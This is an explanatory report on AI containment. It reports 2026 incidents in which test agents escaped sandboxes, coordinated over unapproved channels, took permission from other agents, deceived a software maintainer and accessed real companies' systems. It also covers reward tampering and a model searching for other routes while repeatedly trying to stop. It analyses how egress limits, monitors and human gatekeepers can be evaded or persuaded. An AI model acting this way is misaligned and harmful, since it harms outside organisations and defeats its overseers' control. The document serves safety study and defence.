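Researchers who build self-improving systems still fence something off, usually the part that judges the changes. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes an outside checker that the agent can't edit. An agent that could rewrite its own test could raise its score without getting any better. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), an agent can rewrite its harness and even the procedure for rewriting it, but it can't change the outermost layer. These fences keep improvement measurable and reversible but aren't meant to prevent it, so they support a much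 weaker rule than denying a system all access to its own code.

### Weights that anyone can download

All these agents relied on a model that someone else had trained. If a developer withholds a model's weights, a system trying to build a successor needs a substitute, and distillation can provide a partial one. Anyone who can query a model can distill it this way, by collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them. The imitation is imperfect and requires many answers, but it doesn't require access to the original's weights. The model itself could therefore write training examples for a successor without being able to read its own weights.

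Outsiders can also find out what a model can do. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 through the same kind of connection that software companies use, with some additional information from Anthropic. It is hard to tell from a model's answers alone how its developer produced it, but knowing that a certain level of ability is achievable helps someone trying to build another model.

A much simpler substitute is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long such models take to match the scores of closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its score matched one that the best publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

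Other measures give similar delays. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. The gap may be longer for computer security. Barry compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and estimated a gap of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. It also notes that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the model after its release.

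Switching to a downloaded model would make the most capable system in the world less capable, but it would improve most others. By Raschka's measure, every closed model released publicly before September 2026 was less capable than one that anybody could download in December. An older assistant still in use could therefore find better weights on the internet than the ones its operator is guarding. Some agents in PostTrainBench made this kind of substitution by submitting a finished model they had downloaded when their task was to train one.

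An AI system that downloads an open-weight model still faces obstacles. The model has the aims and habits its developer gave it, so a system that wanted a successor with its own aims would have to retrain it, and agents are still only moderately good at that. Running the model also takes a lot of hardware. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte of memory, so the weights alone would require 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Because open-weight models are available, locking up one model's weights is much less effective than it would otherwise be, and containment depends more on restricting computing power and network access.

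### How long a copy takes to leave

Developers still have good reasons to protect their best weights. A copy of the leading model is worth more than a substitute that is three months old, and the companies' unreleased models may be further ahead. The size of the weights helps. The time needed to copy a file over a network is

time = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

because a byte contains eight bits. The table compares a trillion weights, at one byte each, with 10 megabytes of code.

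| Speed of the connection | One trillion weights | 10 megabytes of code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.08 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 8 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 80 seconds |

Slowing the connection from 1 gigabit to 10 megabits per second means a theft that could happen overnight would take more than a week, giving the people watching the traffic much more time to notice. At 1 megabit per second, the copy would take 93 days, the same as the lag Raschka measured for the best open-weight model. A slower limit would add little protection against a thief who would accept any weights of equal ability.

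None of these limits protects the code. The know-how behind a model, such as the training programs, the settings that worked and the ideas that failed, takes up little space but can be very valuable. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) turned people's experience of training models into written procedures and simple tools for an agent. These raised the post-training score of an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 12.1 to 19.6 without changing the model's weights.

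AI companies treat know-how itself as a secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. But a system that does AI research for the company needs this knowledge.

### Limits on outgoing data in practice

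Egress controls, which restrict outgoing data, make use of the difference in size. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model, aimed mainly at criminals and other attackers without government backing. The more than 100 security measures included a requirement that two people authorise any access to the weights. One of the newer measures limited how fast data could leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Security systems can block unusual flows. Anthropic called these limits "preliminary" and hoped eventually to set them so low that even an attacker who had broken into its systems would find it very hard to extract the weights before being detected.

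A company that sells access to its models has to set the limit high enough to let its answers out. If a service sends its customers a terabyte of text a day, a limit on total traffic has to allow at least that much, which is enough to copy out a trillion-weight model in a day. An intruder who used the whole connection would cut off every customer, and somebody would notice within minutes, but one who used a twentieth of it would need 20 days. The protection therefore depends on the limit, how much spare capacity it leaves, and how closely people watch the traffic.

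By 2026 Anthropic was also limiting where its agents could send data, as with Cowork's list of approved addresses. Such a list can protect secrets that are too small to be protected by a limit on transfer speed.

The weights also have to be wherever the model runs. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay on the company's compliance with its own safety policy, objects that protected weights go to many data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and questions whether the protections would hold against attackers with those companies' resources. Anthropic replied that it applies the same protections in every cloud environment. If so, the limits on outgoing data have to work in data centres that other companies own and run.

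## What models do when something they need is withheld

Locking up code or slowing outgoing data makes something harder for an AI system to reach, but it doesn't remove any reason the system has to seek it. This causes little trouble in a contest, because contestants can try to win the prize. But an AI system may have a task it can't complete by the permitted means, and whatever its operators have withheld may then look like the only way to succeed. During 2026, several organisations reported what models did in that position.

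### Hiding the reward

During training, an AI system receives a score called a reward. It can raise its reward by doing its task well or by interfering with the scoring, a behavior researchers call reward tampering. Tampering can alter the reward function, which is the rule that turns events into a score, or the information that rule uses.

Suppose a robot has to clear ten pieces of litter from a floor, and a program uses a camera to count how many are gone. The robot could rewrite the program, or it could cover the camera so that the floor looks empty. Locking the program would prevent the robot from rewriting it, but the robot could still cover the camera.

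Developers can also keep the reward function secret, but this is hard to sustain during training because every score reveals something about the rule that produced it. If the rule is one of 1,000 candidates and each score is a pass or a fail, about ten well-chosen attempts can identify it, since each attempt can halve the number of candidates left.

Locks and secrecy take away the means of tampering, but engineers have to change how the system judges its own plans to take away the motive. The table shows the value that three versions of the robot would assign to each plan, assuming that rewriting the program could produce a score of 100.

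| Plan | Litter removed | Robot that predicts its future score | Robot that applies today's rule to the camera picture | Robot that applies today's rule to its best estimate of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Rewrite the counting program | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover the camera | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The robot that predicts its future score would rewrite the program. The robot that applies today's rule to the camera picture would cover the camera, but it would gain nothing by rewriting the program, because a changed rule earns no credit under today's rule. The robot that estimates what is really on the floor has no reason to do either. Similarly, Omohundro's chess robot aims to win actual games, so a false entry in the register is of no use to it.

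This remedy works only if engineers can choose the rule a system uses to judge its plans. Developers don't write such a rule into today's language models. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, including any tampering they missed, so they rely heavily on restricting access, keeping information secret and detecting cheating afterwards.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, imagined a human-level system whose only aim was a high score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. It would explore the game's bugs as thoroughly as its intended rules, and could use the bugs to reach 2,147,483,647, the largest number the score field can hold. If the software around the game could record larger numbers, the system would have a reason to get out of the game and into the computer running it. Babcock and colleagues also expected systems that know they are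 being tested to want to pass, "even if they're being tested for a property they lack", and to look for security flaws that would help.

### When searching pays

A simple calculation shows when hiding something should work. A system can do its task honestly and succeed with probability p, or it can search for the withheld answer and succeed with probability q. Searching costs c, which includes the effort and any penalty the system expects. Success is worth V either way. Searching is the better choice when

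qV − c > pV

This is the earlier condition for getting past a barrier, with honest work added as an alternative. In the table, V is 100 and c is 10.

| Situation | p | q | Value of honest work | Value of searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible task, answer easy to find | 0.6 | 0.9 | 60 | 80 |
| Possible task, answer hidden | 0.6 | 0.2 | 60 | 10 |
| Impossible task, answer hidden | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 10 |
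| Impossible task, answer hidden better | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | −5 |

When the task is possible, hiding the answer makes honest work the better choice as long as q is below 0.7. When the task is impossible, the developer has to get q below 0.1, and the hiding place that was good enough before now fails. If the system expects no penalty and has plenty of time, c is close to zero, and so is the limit on q for an impossible task.

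A developer can also reward the system for stopping. If it gets 20 for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, the search in the third row is no longer its best choice, even though the answer is just as easy to find as before.

A system seldom knows at the start that a task is impossible, but repeated failure is evidence that it is. Suppose 22% of tasks are impossible and each honest attempt at any other task succeeds half the time. For a randomly chosen task, the next attempt has a 39% chance of success at the start, 32% after one failure, 15% after three, and 9% after four. After four failures, another honest attempt is worth 9 and searching is worth 10. A model with a budget for hundreds of attempts reaches that point, unless it gives up earlier.

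Real models may not weigh their options like this, but the calculation predicts that they will search mostly during impossible tasks, and more often the longer they work.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. While looking for ways to pass the test, models that should have stayed offline and apart from one another exchanged messages, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

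OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's explanation. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved, which fits the first prediction.

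OpenAI also gave agents different allowances for reasoning, some far larger than its products offer, and found that agents with larger allowances were more likely to probe the sandbox and join the exchange of messages. This fits the explanation that they had concluded their tasks were impossible, but it doesn't prove it, because agents with more time also had more opportunity to come across the messages.

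Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the test's creators thought 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. That is higher than OpenAI's figure of 22%, perhaps because a model could sometimes get a correct answer by an unintended method.

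#### A check that did not exist

Most of the agents had already used a shortcut to get the correct answer to their task. They kept working because they had read in a public description of the test that passing required the right method as well as the right answer. The version of the grader that OpenAI used checked only the answer, so many agents spent days trying to meet a requirement that had no effect on their scores.

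Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents entered Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents had been instructed to use one particular weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. They took the warning seriously enough to look for ways to fool the scorer, but they still kept trying other approaches.

This complicates the case for secrecy, because the calculation depends on the values of p, q and V that the system expects, and those may be wrong. OpenAI had not told the agents how its grader worked, and they guessed wrong, which gave them a reason to search. If they had known that the grader checked only the answer, they would probably have submitted the answers they had. OpenAI would then have recorded unearned passes, but the agents would have had much less reason to go further.

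#### What the models had learned in training

Some of the behaviour began in training, before the test. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says the number of tasks and the instability of its systems make it hard to ensure that every task has a proper solution. In one case, a model had to recreate a program it was not allowed to see. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

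The same model had learned to cooperate. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official tool, and believes that some of them extended this to channels it had not approved. Sharing greatly weakens any protection that relies on a secret being hard to find, because one agent that finds it can tell the rest. About 1,200 agents used the unapproved channel. If each had only a one in 1,000 chance of finding some useful secret, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would find it was about 70%.

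Agents also took instructions from one another. One hesitated because it recognised that its next step would be an unauthorised action against a real company. It went ahead after another agent, which had no power to authorise the action, gave it permission. The rule that only a human gatekeeper can widen a system's access does little if the system accepts permission from anyone.

A small minority of agents refused to take part. A few called the activity unethical and left, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of 533 agents active in the channel during the intrusion, more than 90% soon joined it. All the agents were instances of one of two models or their close variants, so knowing which model is running isn't enough to predict what every copy will do, and a barrier has to hold against the copies most willing to test it.

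#### The effect of the normal product setup

OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later built a test of how often a model would attack the surrounding systems while working on these tasks. Running the model with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold, a far larger reduction than most changes to a barrier could achieve. But OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on this test, so even a hundredfold reduction could leave many attacks.

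OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work for very long periods often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user. On one task, OpenAI had withheld access to a public website, but after an hour of trying, the model posted its results there anyway. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

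OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering their instructions during long tasks, and that training the new model to remember them helped it stay within its limits. The problem in this case was partly forgetting, which tighter containment would not have corrected. The company suspended internal access to the model, added safeguards and then restored limited access. In July it reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since.

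### Disclosures by Anthropic and the UK government

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In each exercise, the model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment.

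At first, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' values. The models had described the real systems as parts of a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence that they believed it. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were reckless about possible harm.

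The investigators reached this view partly by rerunning the model from points in the records after changing what it had seen. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when they gave it stronger signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model stopped in only about 5.5% of reruns from the point where Anthropic's first account had praised it for recognising a real target and stopping.

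Claude Opus 4.7 responded more to being told that it lacked permission. It already recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. The table shows how often it acted against the company in the reruns.

| Change to what the model saw | Only read pages or data | Went further, for example by changing data or scanning for weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 47.9% | 20.8% |
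| A record showing that the company was real | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

A clear prohibition stopped this model completely, with almost no downside. Instructions were much less effective in OpenAI's incident, where agents spent days looking for ways around a rule they had understood. A prohibition is therefore worth including, but a developer can't assume it will work on a different model or a task with no permitted solution.

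#### A model that tried to stop

Anthropic had already discovered a fourth case, from January 2026, and found no others of similar severity in a wider search of about 481 million records. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so the exercise became impossible. The model recognised this and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of another mistake in the setup. It tried to give up seven more times, but between attempts it looked for other ways to finish and eventually gained access to an outside organisation's systems.

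In the calculation, p had fallen to zero and the model had no option to stop. Anthropic considers this case less worrying than the others, largely because the model tried to stop. It also has the most obvious remedy, a working stop command, which might have ended the run before any harm occurred.

To test whether newer models would behave the same way, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%, Opus 5 in 31% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5, so greater ability does not seem to make this behaviour inevitable. Anthropic found some evidence that additional alignment training had reduced the biased reasoning.

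These percentages probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also concluded, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Nobody knows how the same models would have acted if they had been sure it was real.

#### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had a similar incident in late July. It ran a computer security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. Of the 19 actions it counted, 17 were by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts were unsuccessful and caused no real-world harm that the institute knew of.

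In the most serious case, an agent needed approval for its code from a volunteer who maintained a software project, and tried to get it through deception. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the volunteer refused, and the institute discovered the problem when its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. The outcome therefore depended on a volunteer who did not know an AI test was going on.

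Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Faulty setup or capable models

On one interpretation, careless engineering caused these incidents and better engineering will prevent them. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, reviewed a wider set of cases and found that in most, the agent used network access that somebody had provided on purpose or left open by mistake.

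OpenAI's incident involved avoidable mistakes too. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The company was not running its reasoning monitors on these tests, and says they would have raised the alarm more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, adds in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that when OpenAI rebuilt the affected service in early July, it did not fix an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. OpenAI described the incident as an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

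The other interpretation is that capable models now find flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the models got out by combining several previously unknown weaknesses in a supporting service. The company blocked the route it had discovered and restarted the tests on July 7, but by the next day agents had found another. This closely resembles the arms race that Omohundro predicted.

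Ordinary virtual machines may have the same problem. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a researcher who tested an OpenAI model and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain an agent skilled in computer security. Anthropic had reported in May that the virtual machines around its products held, but its evidence came from ordinary use, in which few agents would have been trying to get out.

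The incidents at Anthropic are evidence about how models behave once something is within reach. They provide little evidence about the strength of barriers, because the connection was open. OpenAI's incident did test a barrier, which failed twice in two weeks. Better engineering could have made the attempts rarer and exposed them sooner. Whether it could have produced a sandbox with no undiscovered flaws is much less certain, at least for one that still gave agents the software they needed for their work.

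Removing impossible tasks would help, but no developer can remove all of them. Test designers may not know which tasks have a solution. Users also ask for impossible things, such as a summary of a deleted file or a booking at a restaurant that has closed. OpenAI is therefore training its models to recognise broken tasks and to ask for help or stop, which gives them an incentive to stop. Kai Chen, who runs OpenAI's alignment research team, said of the underlying problems that "it's not something you can solve overnight", according to NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

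James Mickens, one of the designers of Guillotine, considers the problem both technical and political. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, he called the companies' explanations plausible but noted that the public cannot check them. That caution applies most to OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims about what would have happened with the usual safeguards in place, because each company was describing its own products. Wijk and colleagues partly checked OpenAI's account of the agents' behaviour, but they relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read the records, and their agreement with the company excluded the question of how well the safeguards worked.

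### Placing a harmless goal within reach

All these attempts at containment put a system's goal behind a barrier. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses the reverse, which is to give the system the goal of being shut down, which is harmless to achieve, and put that goal where a dangerously capable system would reach it first. Conitzer credits Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, among others, with earlier versions of the idea.

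The design puts one sandbox inside another. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the outer one is as strong as the developers can make it. Between them is a simple button that turns the system off. The system's main goal is to press the button, and its second goal is to help people through a restricted connection, such as text messages. A system that can't get out of the inner sandbox does its work, because that is the best it can achieve, while one that can get out switches itself off before it tries to escape the outer sandbox.

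The developers have to match the inner sandbox to the abilities that worry them. If they worry about unrestricted internet access, they could create a public web page that shuts the system down as soon as the system visits it. If they worry about manipulation, they could set puzzles about what other people are thinking, with the button as the prize. The puzzles should be easier than manipulating a real person, so the system can solve them before it becomes dangerous.

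Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for the design to guarantee safety. Suppose a list of numbers describes a system's abilities, for example its skill at hacking and at persuasion, each out of 10. For every dangerous combination, such as 8 and 6, the following must hold:

1. Some lower combination, such as 5 and 3, is already enough to get out of the inner sandbox, and so is anything above it.
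2. The developers test a system between the two, such as one with 6 and 4, before they try anything stronger.
3. That system immediately gets out and presses the button.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

If all four are true, nobody ever builds a system with 8 and 6, but each of them could be false. Developers may overlook a dangerous ability and provide no easy exit for it. A system could then manipulate people through its text messages without ever getting near the button. A new model might also jump from 4 and 2 straight to 9 and 7, so the first system able to press the button would already be dangerous.

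The third assumption looks especially doubtful after the incidents of 2026. Conitzer notes that an instruction is only one influence on what a language model does, and that a model trained to finish every task might postpone its shutdown until its work was done. OpenAI's agents had clear instructions about which method to use but spent days on others. A system that did want to be shut down might still delay while it made conditions more favourable, build other systems to keep it off, or switch itself off in a far more destructive way than using the button.

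A system could also waste time looking for the exit, although Conitzer expects that developers could make it give up soon. Success could be dangerous too, because people who had depended on a system for years would lose it without warning if it then worked out how to reach the button. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that a system either solves at once or never solves.

The proposal supplements other methods, and developers could try parts of it without making any system want to be shut down. For example, they could provide a stop command that always works and carries no penalty. Opus 4.6 looked for such a command eight times.

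The fourth assumption is that the developers won't strengthen the inner sandbox every time the system switches itself off. A system that keeps doing so does no work, and strengthening the sandbox is the easiest way to get it working again. If they do this after every shutdown, the system will eventually be able to do serious harm before it can reach the button.

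## Whether people will keep access withheld

People who want the system to do more work put pressure on ordinary access restrictions, as they do on the inner sandbox in Conitzer's proposal. A restriction protects the withheld code or resources only while the person who controls access keeps it in place. That person may lift it because the code or resources are useful elsewhere, through inattention, or because somebody talks them into it.

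### Access that pays for itself

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. By May 2026, Claude routinely had that much access, and Anthropic's developers were getting more done as a result. The company widened the access deliberately, reasoning that people give up more by not using a system as it becomes able to do work that once took a person or a team.

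Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives examples of the gains. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers involved. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, which would normally have taken two or three days. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. In a poll of 130 research staff that March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

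Access can help safety work too. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. A company that refused all such access would give up these benefits as well as the commercial ones.

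*If Anyone Builds It* argues that developers won't keep their systems confined, because an AI that can read email and use the web earns more money. A company that did confine its AI might lose to a more reckless competitor, which would then shape the future.

The economic case for granting access is sound for the company, but the company does not bear all of the risk. Suppose some access earns £10 million a year and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a £20 billion disaster, of which the company would pay £5 billion. The company's expected loss is £5 million a year, so granting the access makes sense for it, but the expected loss to everyone is £20 million a year, twice the gain.

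### Models that write their developers' code

Barring an AI system from its own code now conflicts with how the leading companies write software. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models write most of the code at the major AI companies.

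Two figures from September concern research more directly. OpenAI said its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). On that measure, agents do three quarters of the total. Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). These numbers measure different things, and all come from the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information".

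Much of this code, such as a billing page, doesn't affect how a model behaves. But the crashing training jobs were part of how Anthropic makes its models, and a strict rule would have kept Claude away from them. To follow the rule, a company would have to separate the harness and training code from everything else and have people write the harness and training code by hand.

A weaker rule would let the model write changes and leave people to decide which ones to install. Google's engineers, for example, approve the code its AI generates. The difficulty is that people review code much more slowly than models write it. A formula called Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. If writing takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

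1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose writing takes 80% of the time and review takes 20%. Making the writing eight times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 3.3, and even instant writing would raise that only to 5. If AI made both the writing and the review eight times faster, the factor would be 8. Such a company gains much more from handing the review to AI than from speeding up the writing further.

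Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides independent evidence from 300 million work events at 718 firms. Coding agents raised productivity, but reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and the firms' output rose by less than the gain in coding. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it is added to the codebase. This is a useful check, which the company estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai. But if a model writes the changes and a closely related model becomes the main reviewer, writing code and installing it will barely be separate steps.

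### Approval without attention

Asking a person's permission works only if the person reads the request. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and that, within weeks of launch, they were paying less attention to each request as the number of requests grew.

The 93% approval rate alone does not show that users were careless, because careful users would also approve 93% of requests if that share were reasonable. Measuring users' attention would require knowing how many harmful requests they approved, a figure Anthropic has not published. Anthropic's observation that users became less diligent as they received more requests is better evidence of carelessness.

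If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who approves everything without reading makes the right choice 99.9% of the time and saves a lot of effort. Adding more harmless requests makes the harmful ones rarer, so reading seems even less worthwhile. It also leaves less time to read each request, and someone who can spare 20 minutes a day has only 12 seconds for each of 100 requests.

Anthropic's sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, which would leave 16 of those 100 requests and allow 75 seconds for each. The remaining requests are also more informative, because they concern actions outside the sandbox's limits. Asking less often can therefore improve oversight, as long as a barrier covers the actions people no longer check.

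Experienced users automatically approve requests about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt Claude more often while it is working. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching the overall direction. Anthropic doubts that this will last, because it becomes harder to notice an agent straying from its task as users give more ambitious commands and supervise several agents at once.

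### Talking a gatekeeper round

A gatekeeper who pays full attention might still decide to grant access. Eliezer Yudkowsky began testing this in 2002 with a game called the AI-box experiment. Two people talk by text chat, one playing an AI confined to a box and the other playing its gatekeeper. The AI player wins by persuading the gatekeeper to let the AI out, and the gatekeeper wins by refusing until time runs out.

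Bloom and Multicore's *AI Boxing (Containment)* records that Yudkowsky played five games against people who had approached him, and that his opponents had to listen for at least two hours. Justin Corwin played 26 games, with no time limit, against people he had approached. Both won many of their games but not all. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky won one game in which his opponent stood to lose $20 and he stood to lose nothing. He says he used no trick such as offering the opponent $21 to concede.

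Nobody outside the games knows how the winners did it, because Yudkowsky never published the conversations. Bloom and Multicore list ways an AI might persuade the gatekeeper, such as offering great wealth, claiming that only it can prevent a disaster, or predicting a disaster that then happens.

The games disproved the claim that no sane person would ever open the box, but they prove little else. Five games are too few to measure anyone's skill, because a player with an even chance in each would win four or more about 19% of the time. The opponents were volunteers who knew that giving in would not release a real AI. But the persuaders were human, and a system more persuasive than any person might do better.

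*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more relevant here because giving money, like granting access, is a decision with a downside.

In an experiment with 3,160 people, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) had a chatbot argue covertly against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. If gatekeepers respond the same way, open argument is the greater danger, and a colleague reading the record could recognise it.

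Neither study tested trained gatekeepers. A member of the public with a mild opinion about economic policy has not been told to keep it, and has no colleague to consult and no reason to suspect the other party. Training and written procedures should make a gatekeeper harder to persuade, although nobody has shown by how much. But the studies report averages, and a system that can approach many gatekeepers needs to persuade only the most persuadable one.

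Requiring two people to approve access helps if they judge separately. If an argument has a 20% chance of convincing each of them independently, it has a 4% chance of convincing both. If they find the same things convincing, the chance stays closer to 20%.

Evidence from real cases is mixed. In the AI Security Institute's July incident, a volunteer with no special training refused the agent that tried to deceive them. But in Anthropic's February exercise, an employee ran harmful instructions because a researcher's email made them look like ordinary work.

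*If Anyone Builds It* makes a broader argument that an AI can act on the world even if its gatekeeper never decides to give it more access. Suppose an AI may talk only to Alice, who wants it to invent new technology. Alice will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand, and the AI can then act through her. This is a serious problem for inventions that nobody can check, but much less of one when Alice can check the answer without trusting its source, as she can with a computer-checked proof.

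### OpenAI's pause of August 2026

A company can try to resist all these pressures by committing in advance to withhold something. Anthropic says a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it, and who decides. OpenAI's first pause in development for safety reasons, announced in August 2026, partly met these requirements.

The July incident and early evidence about Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, prompted the measures. Astra seemed likely to reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety policy calls "Critical". According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. The measures covered different systems for different lengths of time. In the table, "reinforcement learning" means training that uses rewards.

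| What OpenAI withheld | From which systems | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Running code, and tools that could reach the internet | Frontier models on its research computers | OpenAI had reviewed each use separately |
| Reinforcement learning | The latest models intended for release | Two weeks had passed |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | A future frontier model | Smaller runs had given more evidence of alignment and tested the safeguards |
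| Many research and testing jobs | Astra and models specialised in computer security | The jobs had moved to more secure environments |

OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough to start the largest run, and it would judge that itself. It said it intended to involve outside organisations later. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the series.

OpenAI also created a rule for stopping individual runs. Automated monitors look for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft, and alert the company's safety, security and research teams if a model seems to have crossed a critical boundary. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They are therefore meant to stop a run when in doubt, whereas tired users tend to approve permission requests. But a person still has to pause the run, so it might continue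 if nobody answers the alert. The monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

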